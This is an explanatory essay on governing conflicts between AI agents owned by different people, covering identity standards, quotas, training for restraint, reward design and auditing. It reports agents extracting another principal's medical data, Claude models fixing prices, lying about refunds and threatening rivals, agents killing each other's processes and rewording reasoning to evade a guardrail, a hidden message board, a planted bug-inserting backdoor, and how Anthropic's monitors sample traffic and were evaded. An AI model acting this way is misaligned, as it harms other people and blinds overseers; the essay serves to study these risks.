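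A victim also can't always see who the attacker is. Microsoft's testers told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the other agent's set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages it obtained the medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and disability arrangements of the other agent's principal, and passed them on. The victim could have reported only the agent that asked the questions, whose owner knew nothing about it. To find the attacker, a platform needs records of which agent told what to whom.

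The trial also gave evidence that agents can spread restraint, as well as rumours, without a central authority. After the attacks set off a discussion, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Others later used its language to refuse attacks that had worked before. But a few cautious agents don't make a network safe, and the trial can't show how common such attacks are because the testers staged them all.

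### Whose agent was it?

An agent with ten false reports under EscRepVote needs 330 accurate ones to restore its reputation, but it could instead open a new account and start again with a reputation of 2/3. Penalties therefore work only if agents can't easily discard their identities.

Websites often identify a program by the name it gives or by its network address. But a program can give any name, and many customers of a cloud company may share the company's addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, proposes a stronger method. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret *private key* and publishes a matching *public key* at a web address. It signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The website fetches the public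 key to check the signature, and can then log, limit or block all requests signed under that web address.

The signature doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing. A company can also abandon its address and set up another, so the method mainly helps honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Someone who intercepts a request may also be able to impersonate the agent by reusing the signature on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can limit what a thief could do by signing more of the request.

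Adoption is at an early stage. The security firm DataDome found that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but that few carried a signature by the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

Even with a perfect signature from Muse, the shop would know only that Muse sent the request. If Amal and Beth both use Muse and Amal's agent floods the shop, blocking Muse also blocks Beth and perhaps a million other people. One remedy is a *hashed user ID*, a scrambled code that stands for one user's account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use such codes to act against one account behind a shared agent. The shop could then block Amal's agent without knowing Amal's name.

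Codes like this could endanger privacy if each user had the same code everywhere. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services will combine what they know about a person's agents. Someone's agent might look for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that, but a shared identifier could let companies piece it together. Giving each user a different code for each shop would be safer. Shops could then enforce their own rules but couldn't easily warn each other about Amal, which seems acceptable for ordinary shopping but perhaps not where the harm is serious.

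### What the American standards project covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose priorities include agent identity and authorisation. The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. An identity that expires after each task limits the damage if someone steals it, but it also erases the agent's record, so the record would have to belong to the owner. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

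In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that each agent needs its own identifier and login details, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many people now give an agent their own password. If Amal does that, the shop's records can't show whether Amal or the agent placed an order.

This work will help most inside companies. NIST's planned demonstration covers agents in enterprise settings, where one organisation can issue and withdraw every identity. The approach would suit two teams whose agents share a backend. A shop doesn't have that control over its customers' agents. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are harder and that work on tying agents' credentials to users is at an early stage.

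Some agents will probably never identify themselves, because they work inside a customer's own browser. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital therefore recommends checks on the agent as well as limits on the action, including spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything irreversible, and a receipt. A shop that limits each household to two pairs of a scarce shoe doesn't need to know whether a human or an agent placed the order.

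### Quotas per owner and walls between agents

A limit on each owner is harder to get around than a limit on each account, but the service has to recognise the owner. If Muse gives Amal one code at a shop, all the requests Muse sends for him can count towards one quota, however many helper agents it starts. If he also uses an agent from OpenAI, he gets a second code and a second quota. The shop could close this gap by tying quotas to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified payment card or a delivery address. Neither is perfect, since a family may share an address and a reseller may have many cards.

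A quota only has to make cheating unprofitable. If a second verified account costs Amal $20 and the extra requests are worth $5 to him, he has no reason to open one. The same $20 cost does little to deter a reseller who can make $200 on each pair of shoes.

Where agents share a server, separating them is more reliable than punishing them after they do harm. A *container* gives an agent its own files and its own list of processes, and the server can cap the memory it uses. Amal's agent then can't end Beth's process, because it can't see it. NIST recommends closed environments like this for agents that run on a person's own computer. Containers prevent harm without anyone having to judge which agent started a conflict, but only if they are set up correctly. The maths agents at Anthropic began killing each other's processes after a fault put them in the same directory.

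Keeping agents apart can't protect Beth in places where they have to meet, such as a market or a shop's public website. A platform there still has to judge some complaints, and it will get some of them wrong. Beth should be able to learn which rule her agent supposedly broke, see the evidence and appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. While she waits, the platform could slow her agent down instead of shutting it out, unless the agent seems dangerous.

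People can't review everything, though. NIST warns that users who face constant requests for approval begin to click "allow" without thinking, and a reviewer with 5,000 complaints a day might do the same. Automatic checks could handle the small penalties so people have time to review appeals against the large ones.

### How Wikipedia governs its bots

Wikipedia has faced a smaller version of this problem for two decades. Volunteers run *bots*, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links and removing vandalism, and many bots work on the same pages. On the English Wikipedia, anyone who wants to run a bot generally needs approval first. The operator explains what the bot will do and how often it will edit, other editors can object, and a group of experienced volunteers usually orders a short trial before deciding.

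An approved bot edits under its own account, which names the operator responsible for what the bot does. The policy's suggested rate for work that isn't urgent is about one edit every ten seconds. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions, and editors can ask the approvals group to reconsider a decision.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, studied ten years of Wikipedia edits in 13 languages and counted *reverts*, edits that undo somebody else's. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human reverted other humans about 3 times. The paper concluded that even bots built to be helpful can keep reverting each other for years.

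R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year, but also read the bots' edit summaries and looked into what the bots were for. They found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. Suppose the page "Bicycles" redirects to "Bicycle", and an editor renames that article "Bike". A bot updates the redirect. When another editor restores the old name, a second bot changes the redirect back. The count records one bot undoing another's work, but both bots are doing what people want, and they aren't in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker found some genuine conflicts, but they were rare.

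The second study is more convincing because it looked at what the edits did. The dispute also shows a risk of automating enforcement. A platform that treated every revert as an attack would have penalized some of Wikipedia's most useful bots, especially the busiest ones.

Wikipedia's bots are easier to govern than today's agents. Most of them do one narrow job that the operator can describe in advance, while an agent with a general goal may improvise something that nobody approved. The English Wikipedia also has only a few hundred bots, whereas millions of people have accounts for Muse alone. Volunteers could not run a trial of each of those agents. A platform could instead approve the company that runs them, provided the company can identify the user whose agent caused any complaint and stop that agent quickly.

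## Can restraint be trained?

Walls and penalties act on an agent that already exists. Its developer can act earlier, through training, which shapes what the agent does when nobody is enforcing anything. Training usually includes *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. If obstructing others raises the score, the model can learn to obstruct them even though nobody asked it to.

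### How agents learned to attack over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, saw this happen in a simple game called Gathering, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents collected apples in a simulated field. Each apple earned one point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earned no points.

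The agents learned over 40 million steps of play. They fired the beam often when apples were scarce and an agent that was hit stayed away for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or the absence was short. When an agent's use of the beam changed during training, it almost always increased.

Removing a rival benefited an agent indirectly, by leaving it more apples. Suppose an agent can pick up at most five apples in ten steps, and only four grow in that time, so two agents get two each. An agent that spends ten steps aiming at its rival gives up two apples. If the rival then disappears for 25 steps, the agent collects ten apples in that time instead of five. But if twenty apples grow every ten steps, each agent picks up five whether or not the other is there, so it gains nothing by removing its rival.

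Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive in Gathering, where an attacker has the apples to itself for a while before the victim can retaliate. In the server game, thinking ahead favoured restraint because the victim could retaliate at every later meeting. Teaching an agent to think ahead therefore doesn't reliably make it peaceful.

Larger neural networks also attacked more, probably because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and earned more by catching it together. Larger networks cooperated more in this game because coordinating a hunt took more skill than hunting alone. Something similar may be true of Claude, whose more capable versions were quicker both to use force and to reach a truce.

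These agents had tiny networks and weren't trained on any text about fairness, so we can't use Gathering to estimate how often a language model would learn to attack. But it shows that agents can learn to shoot each other even when a developer rewards them only for collecting apples. Researchers still use the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' strategies, and the description of the game includes a warning that aggression wastes time and lowers the group's total.

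### What business training may have done to Claude

The clearest recent evidence comes from successive Claude models. Andon Labs reports that in its vending-machine tests, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic offered a partial explanation in the system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents, and found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which didn't misbehave in the same ways but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

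We can only infer why the training had this effect. Suppose a practice supplier charges $2.55 for a can and lowers the price to $2.00 when the agent mentions a cheaper offer. The agent saves 55 cents whether or not the offer exists. Inventing an offer is less work than finding one, so a score that counts only money will favour inventing offers.

| Model (2026) | What Anthropic said about its training | What Andon Labs observed |
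|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Included business and adversarial-agent training | Cartels, false claims about refunds, control of a rival's prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Left that training out | Fewer cartels; no deception or power-seeking found |
| Fable 5 | Aimed at the values in Claude's constitution | Cartels, an invented quote, a plan to control a rival's supplies |
| Opus 5 | Aimed at the values in Claude's constitution | Price-fixing in every July Arena game; 11 broken truces |

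Some accounts claim more than Anthropic did. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that the training led Claude to form cartels and threaten rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, and that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. But Anthropic's explanation is about Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs the only machine, and includes nothing about cartels or threats.

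The behaviours didn't disappear, either. In one run Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Andon Labs found that it also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. It is also unclear whether the habits began with the training that Anthropic removed. Opus 4.6 had them too, but the only model Anthropic names as having received that training is Opus 4.7, which it gives as an example.

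It is also unclear how much removing the training hurt the model's performance. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Both failures would be expected from a model with less practice against cheats. But Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, perhaps because shorter reasoning let it remember more of the year. It still earned less than Opus 4.7, so the missing training may account for part of the gap.

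The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* also raises the worry that the same change made the model easier to hijack with *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less resistant to such attacks than Opus 4.7, though its safeguards closed the gap in practice. The commentator suspects that the business training caused the drop in resistance. If that is right, an agent that has never practised against cheats endangers others as well as its owner, because an attacker can turn it against them.

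The later models are harder to explain. Fable 5 appeared twelve days after Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs judged it a partial step back towards the earlier models. Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. Some of this training may have gone into Fable 5 and Opus 5 and brought the old habits back, but this is a guess, since Anthropic wrote its explanation before either model was released.

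Models from other developers sometimes behaved similarly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The cause of such conduct is therefore not unique to Anthropic's methods. Any training that rewards profit regardless of how the agent makes it could have the same effect.

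### Writing the rule into the prompt

The easiest remedy requires no extra training, only a rule in the *prompt*, the instructions an agent reads before it starts. Amal could write, "Never end or block a process that you didn't start." He can add the rule immediately and make it as specific as he likes.

Simulations by the American company Emergence AI in May 2026 give some idea of how well agents follow such rules. Desmarais reports in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that the company ran five worlds of ten agents each for just over two weeks. The company told all the agents not to steal, commit arson or violence, deceive or hoard. The agents had to earn energy to survive, and could also die if their council voted for it.

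| Agents in the world | Crimes | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 183 in four days | All died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Over 680 in 15 days | Crimes still rising when the study stopped |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Claude | 0 | All survived |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died, after which crime levelled off |

The Gemini and Grok groups each committed about 45 crimes a day. Gemini's total was far higher because Grok's agents died sooner. Both groups knew the rule and broke it constantly.

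GPT-5 Mini's agents almost never broke the rule, but they died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. An agent that gives up as soon as another gets in its way would get nothing done for its owner, yet it would also look well behaved if someone counted only attacks.

Claude's agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some in the mixed world. The rules were the same in both worlds, so the presence of other models' agents mattered. Emergence calls this "normative drift". Desmarais doesn't report how many of the 352 crimes were Claude's or whether its agents were retaliating. One world of each kind is also too few to rank the models. Every world had the rules, so there is no way to tell from the study how many crimes they prevented.

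Another weakness of a list of prohibitions is that the more precise a rule is, the more easily an agent can conclude that anything outside it is allowed. In Andon Labs' test, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for colluding. It found no rule that named price coordination, called it "a business strategy" and went ahead. Amal also can't add prohibitions to the prompt for Beth's agent, only to the prompt for his own.

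### Training on a constitution

A developer can instead train the model on written values and the reasons for them, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. If that works, the agent needs no rule against price coordination, because it understands that customers would pay higher prices. The model would also keep these values under every prompt, including prompts written by people who never thought about other agents.

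Anthropic says it wants Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all to behave in line with its constitution, but their results in the market varied a good deal. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated audit and reported particularly high adherence to the constitution, yet the model joined in price-fixing in all six of its Arena games.

Both findings can be true. The audit consists largely of simulated tasks and conversations, and a model may learn to treat users well without applying the same standards to competitors. For example, the deception score in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 counts lies to human users, so a lie to a rival's agent might not count. A model may also decide that its values don't apply to characters in a simulation.

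Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and later looked for a more respectable name for it, so ignorance isn't the problem. Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave when training rewards it but dislike seeing themselves as bad, so they find excuses. If so, more text about values could improve the excuses without changing the conduct, unless the reward changes too.

An agent's reasons matter as well as its actions. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical deals, it seemed to be motivated mostly by fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because, in its words, "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Either reason protects customers while somebody is watching, but only the older model's would still apply to an agent that was sure nobody would find out, as agents running unsupervised often are.

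Training on values could also make an agent too restrained, if it came to regard any loss to a competitor as harm. It would then give up the shoes to Beth's agent. To prevent this, the training examples should include hard but fair competition, such as a seller who rightly undercuts a rival.

### Rewards that count other agents

Another approach is to put other agents into the score itself. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, worked out a simple version for an agent that finishes its task before others use the same space. At every step except the last, it receives only its own reward, multiplied by a weight *α*₁. At the last step it receives:

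*α*₁ × own reward + *γ* × *α*₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s′*)

Here *s′* is the state the agent leaves behind. Each *V* is a guess at how well somebody else could do from there, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right, so the sum is the future success others can expect. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much the agent values its own success and that of others, so an agent with *α*₂ set to zero is selfish.

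For agents that work at the same time, the researchers add a share of the others' expected reward at every step:

*α*₁ × own reward + Σ *αᵢ* × expected reward of agent *i*

The test used a small simulated world where two agents each had to build a box in a workshop. The workshop needed a key, and there was only one. The first agent learned with its own weight fixed at 1, while the second followed a fixed routine. Each step subtracted a point, so rewards were negative.

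| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent learned | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Return the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. Letting the other go first loses the agent 8 points and spares the other 8, so the weight must be above 1. Very little concern was enough to remove nearly all the harm. This is encouraging for cases like the crowded job queue, where agents could have spared each other a lot of trouble with almost no loss to themselves.

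In a market, though, the formula has a serious flaw, because it can't distinguish competition from sabotage. It counts how much others lose but not how they lose it. Say the last pair of shoes is worth 10 points to Amal and 12 to Beth. With a weight of 1 on Beth's loss, Amal's agent gives up the shoes he sent it to buy. With a weight of 0.5, it counts her loss as 6 and buys them, as Amal would want. But the sum is the same if Amal's agent wins by jamming Beth's agent, since Amal still gains 10 and Beth still loses 12.

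Whom the formula includes also matters. If Amal's agent counts Beth's vending profits but not her customers' money, then agreeing to raise both prices looks generous. An agent that counts everybody equally may sacrifice one agent for the rest. Suppose an orchard yields 60 apples when four agents pick there and 100 when only three do, because overpicking kills the trees. Driving one agent out then raises the total by 40, even though that agent gets nothing. The game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) is similar, because an apple patch that agents strip bare never grows back, and agents can protect it by temporarily knocking each other out.

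The agent also needs to know what others want. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent estimates this by imagining the rewards it would get in the other's position, which works only if the two want similar things. An agent told to write Rust might conclude that the TypeScript agent would be happy with Rust. Asking would be better, but an agent that expects a considerate listener can exaggerate. For example, Beth's agent could say that the shoes are worth 1,000 points to her.

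Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They offer no way to estimate other agents' goals realistically, and they note that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales. In some cases their agent would have a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only when it stops. The same formula with a negative weight would train an agent to harm others.

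### Penalties for harming bystanders

A milder design penalizes an agent for leaving others worse off but gives it no credit for helping. The *Be Considerate* version replaces *V*(*s′*) with the lower of what others can expect when the agent finishes and what they could expect when it started. If Beth could expect 10 points at the start and 4 at the end, the agent's score includes 4. If she could expect 15 at the end, the score includes only 10. Amal's agent then has no reason to do Beth's work, which is appropriate because it works for Amal.

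Whether such a penalty protects anyone depends on how it is defined. One earlier design that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues review penalises an agent for losing access to situations it could have reached. This keeps a robot from breaking a vase it can't repair, but it does little for Beth, because ending her process may not stop Amal's agent from reaching anything. A penalty that compares only the start and end of a task would not apply if an agent locked Beth out of a shared server for an hour and restored her access just before finishing.

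Fair competition also leaves rivals worse off, so an agent with a strong penalty for doing that might stop competing. Measuring what Beth's agent can still do, instead of how much it earns, could help. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention work that rewards an assistant for increasing a person's "empowerment", their ability to control what happens. Beth can still set her prices and restock her machine if Amal's agent undercuts her, but not if it locks her account. A penalty for reducing a rival's empowerment would come closer to a ban on sabotage, although buying the last pair of shoes also takes an option away from someone else.

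Any penalty can train an agent to hide harm if the trainers miss some of it. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by interfering and loses 30 whenever the trainers catch it. If they catch half of all cases, the agent loses 5 points on average and learns to stop. If a disguise takes 1 point off the gain and cuts the chance of detection to one in ten, the agent gains 6 on average and learns to use the disguise. Anderson therefore argues that adding another language model to look for bad behaviour won't solve the problem. As long as the behaviour still gains more points than it loses, training pushes agents to do it more subtly.

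Trainers have an advantage over platforms because they can record every command on a practice server, so an agent can hardly hide that it killed a process. Misleading emails are much harder to score automatically. A penalty is therefore likely to reduce lockouts and killed processes first, and it could push agents towards deception unless trainers also prevent deception from increasing an agent's reward.

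### Practice with partners who differ

These methods give an agent little experience of sorting out a collision. A developer could provide it by training agents on tasks that get in each other's way but have a solution. For example, two jobs might fit into a server's memory only if they run one after the other, or two teams might want different versions of a file that could sit in separate folders. The score would depend on whether both principals got what they could reasonably have expected and whether any agent did wrongful damage.

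What an agent learns from this depends on whom it practises with. Anderson describes how some likely kinds of group training could go wrong:

- Agents that train only with helpful colleagues may learn to go along with the group. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take tasks from a supervising agent was an important reason why its agents deferred to each other during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Those agents set up a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it.
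- Agents that receive credit for their apparent contribution have a reason to exaggerate it and to make their own work hard for others to copy.
- Agents that train to beat each other may learn to threaten and exploit.

The Hugging Face attack is imperfect evidence about deference, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with fewer refusals, and the agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But it is still a reason not to treat cooperation as good in itself, since agents that had learned only to avoid conflict could have joined in just as readily.

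The share of hostile partners in training matters as much as their variety. Amal's agent mistook 40% of accidents for attacks, and because only 5% of collisions were attacks, only about one in ten of its suspicions was right. If half of the collisions in training were attacks, the same agent would be right two times in three, and training would reward suspicion. Training against cheats may therefore teach an agent to suspect honest partners too often, even if each lesson is correct.

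A sensible mix of training partners would include many confused or clumsy agents, a few hostile ones, and models from other developers. Copies of one model can develop habits that work only among themselves, and Claude's behaviour in the mixed Emergence world is a reason not to assume that agents that behave well with their copies will also behave well with other models. Some exercises should have no solution that the agents can reach alone, so that the right move is to stop and ask a person. If every conflict had a compromise, an agent might learn to impose one, as the migration agents did when they held a speed contest without asking their users.

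Even this training could produce agents that give up. If developers punish every fight and give only a small reward for finishing the task, the safest policy is to leave whenever another agent appears. Developers can counter this by scoring an unnecessary withdrawal as a failure. They can also train the agent with partners that exploit anyone who yields, so that it has to learn to defend its own work without attacking theirs.

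### What the migration experiment can tell us about training

Mythos 5 ended almost all of its migration runs in a truce, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly fought to a lockout or never settled. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the newer model to cooperate, which would be a natural explanation for the difference.

The results show that a model can reach truces without a special instruction in its prompt, so whatever made the difference was already in the model. But the model need not have learned anything specific about how to treat other agents. A model that is better at working out why somebody keeps replacing its code would also reach more truces.

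Removing business and adversarial-agent training may also have had an influence. Opus 4.8, which was trained without it, made some truces and apologised in writing. That fits the idea that practice against hostile agents makes a model quicker to see others as enemies. But the difference could equally be because Opus 4.8 is newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic hasn't said whether Opus 4.6 had that training.

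One comparison avoids most of these complications. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, and that Fable 5 differs only in having extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. So the model that made peace in 98% of its server runs is essentially the model that started every price-fixing deal in the June Arena. Its truces can't have come from a general respect for people outside the conversation, because the vending-machine customers would then have benefited too. More likely, it had become good at working out what other agents want and offering them terms, which would explain both the truces on the servers and the price-fixing in the market.

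A developer could test what training contributes by training two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on resolvable collisions and the other on ordinary coding tasks. Both copies would then take the migration test with unfamiliar partners and enter a market where they could fix prices. If the first copy reached more truces than the second without forming more cartels, that would be good evidence that the training had taught restraint. If it reached more truces but also formed more cartels, it would only have learned to make deals.

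## How can restraint be audited?

A developer that has trained an agent to leave other owners' agents alone still has to check that it does. The developer can stage conflicts between agents or search the records of agents doing real work. It can stage as many conflicts as its budget allows, but an agent may notice that the situation is artificial. Records show how agents behave in situations nobody arranged, but they may contain very few conflicts.

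An exercise in Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that auditors need both staged tests and records of real use. The company trained a model to put bugs into code, but only in sessions that came after several others with the same memory file. A staged audit missed this behavior. Monitoring software could detect it, but Anthropic's staff didn't use models in a way that would have triggered it, so records of real use would have contained no examples. An agent that attacks only when it shares a directory with strangers could escape detection in the same way.

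### How Anthropic searches its records

*Offline monitoring*, in which software reads agents' records after they have acted, can find harm but not prevent it. It uncovered the fight among the maths agents. Anthropic described a system for Mythos Preview in which two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 read the traffic of most internal users.

The first monitor receives only a model's response, including its written reasoning. It checks every response from the most common agent software, and 5% of other responses that show signs of tool use. The second monitor also receives the prompt. It checks a quarter of the responses in which agents on the common software take an action, a much smaller sample of other traffic, and everything the first monitor flags. Other programs then filter out common false alarms and pick out the most worrying actions. Researchers also read about 50 records a week.

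This design is better at catching long campaigns than single attacks. If the second monitor samples actions independently, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a record of ten (1 − 0.75¹⁰). But if Amal's agent ends Beth's process with one short command, the second monitor has only a 25% chance of sampling it. The first monitor would read the command, but "end process 4121" looks the same whether the process belongs to Amal or Beth, and the list of owners may be in the prompt. The maths agents were easier to catch because they also launched decoys and wrote scripts to kill their neighbours.

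The first monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic, which would be 12,000 flags in a million responses. People can read only a tiny fraction of those, so they might never see that an agent killed a colleague's process if the software ranks it below more alarming behaviour.

Anthropic also tested what the monitors miss. The first monitor caught 72% of single responses written to imitate a misaligned model. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the system, and their best strategy evaded the second monitor almost every time. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit such gaps unless somebody tells them the details. That may be right, but the maths agents reworded their reasoning to get past a guardrail they had imagined, and the first monitor relies heavily on the reasoning of the models it checks.

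The company has since extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitoring still doesn't cover shopping agents like Amal's and Beth's, which work for customers.

### What a rate below one in 10,000 can hide

Anthropic reported several kinds of misconduct by Mythos 5 at a rate of less than 0.01% of all monitored responses. For self-deleting scripts, the rate was below 0.001%.

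Small percentages can still mean many cases. If a company's agents produce 10 million responses a day, 0.01% is 1,000 a day.

An agent also produces many responses during one task. Suppose a typical task takes 200 responses, and one response in 100,000 contains an attack on another agent. If each attack happens in a different task, that is one attack in every 500 tasks. If only one task in 50 involves another person's agent, an attack happens in one of every ten of those tasks. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as attacks in 0.001% of responses or in 10% of the tasks where an attack was possible.

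The reported rate also leaves out attacks the monitors missed. If the monitors catch 72% of attacks, the true number is about 1.4 times the number found.

### What a staged collision should vary

In the migration experiment, Anthropic gave every group of agents the same situation. This was a fair way to compare models, but it couldn't show which features of the situation led to the fighting. A better test would vary at least five of them:

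| Feature | First version | Second version | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the other agent known? | Files change without explanation | A note says another agent is at work | The agent attacks because it is confused |
| Whose agent is it? | A colleague's | A stranger's | The agent protects only its own side |
| Would force work? | The agent can end the other's process | The server blocks any attempt | The agent attacks only when it expects to succeed |
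| Can it reach a human? | Somebody answers within minutes | Nobody answers | Its restraint depends on supervision |
| Does its principal urge it to win? | "Finish the migration" | "Finish first, whatever it takes" | Pressure from its principal overrides its restraint |

The third feature matters because good behaviour is little evidence of restraint if the agent couldn't have behaved badly. An agent without administrator rights can't lock anyone's account, however hostile it is.

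Five features with two versions each give 32 combinations. Running each one 120 times, as Anthropic did with its single situation, would take 3,840 runs per model. The tester could instead run each combination 30 times, for a total of 960. Thirty runs are too few to show much about any one combination, but the tester can still find out whether a reachable human makes a difference by comparing the 480 runs that had one with the 480 that didn't.

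The test should also include runs where stopping the other agent is right, for instance because the server's owner has ordered it and the agent can confirm the order. Otherwise an agent that never stops another agent would get a perfect score. The server should record who ended which process, so that the result doesn't depend on the agents' own accounts.

### A simple measure of avoidable harm

Counting attacks misses harm that an agent does by using too much capacity. A tester could instead measure how much work a rival gets done beside different neighbours. The numbers here are only an illustration:

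| The rival's neighbour | Tasks the rival completes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An idle agent | 80 |
| A considerate agent | 72 |
| The agent under test | 60 |

Beside the agent under test, the rival completes 20 fewer tasks than beside an idle one. But 8 of those are the ordinary cost of sharing a server, since the rival would lose them beside a considerate agent too. The other 12 are avoidable:

avoidable harm = (72 − 60) / 80 = 15%

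The result depends on what counts as considerate. The comparison agent could follow ordinary good practice for using shared capacity, such as backing off after a refusal. It must also do a full job for its own principal, or the standard would favour agents that do nothing. The tester should report both agents' output. If the considerate agent finishes 75 of its own tasks and the agent under test finishes 78, the agent under test has gained 3 tasks by preventing its rival from finishing 12.

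With only 100 tasks in each condition, a gap of 12 tasks could be due to chance. With 400 in each and the same percentages, the true gap would probably be between about 5 and 19 tasks per hundred.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent behaved well. If Amal's agent tries to delete Beth's files and fails, it does no measurable harm, but it has still attempted sabotage. The tester should count such attempts separately.

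### What 120 clean runs can prove

Suppose an agent attacks nobody in 120 staged collisions. If its true rate of attack were 2.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 120 clean runs rule out rates above roughly 2.5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A 2.5% rate would mean about 2,500 attacks in 100,000 collisions.

A clean record can only show that the rate of a behaviour is below roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs. At four hours each, as in the migration experiment, that is 120,000 hours of testing. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of audits to measure well.

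The 2.5% limit also applies only to the situation tested. An agent could be peaceful in 120 disputes over a programming language and still attack in a dispute over memory.

### Do system cards test agents together?

Anderson wrote in an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation that, as of August 2026, system cards included almost no tests of several agents together. The exceptions Anderson named were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's cards are mostly consistent with this, although the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 already included capability tests of the same kind.

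| Anthropic's system card (2026) | Tests of agents working as a team | Coverage of conflict between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Web research and rebuilding programs | One turf war found by monitoring; a section on Andon Labs' outside testing |
| Opus 5, July | Web research and rebuilding programs | Anthropic promised to add analysis of multi-agent settings |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September | Rebuilding programs | Anthropic called its coverage of multi-agent scenarios "relatively thin" |

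The team tests measure whether several agents do better than one. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported that a team of ten scored 93.6% on a test of finding obscure facts online, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. On a test of rebuilding programs, a team of five matched the score of a single agent and got there 2.2 times as fast. But all the agents in a team had the same task, and on the programming test each worked in its own copy of the code. These tests therefore can't show what an agent does when an agent working for someone else is in its way.

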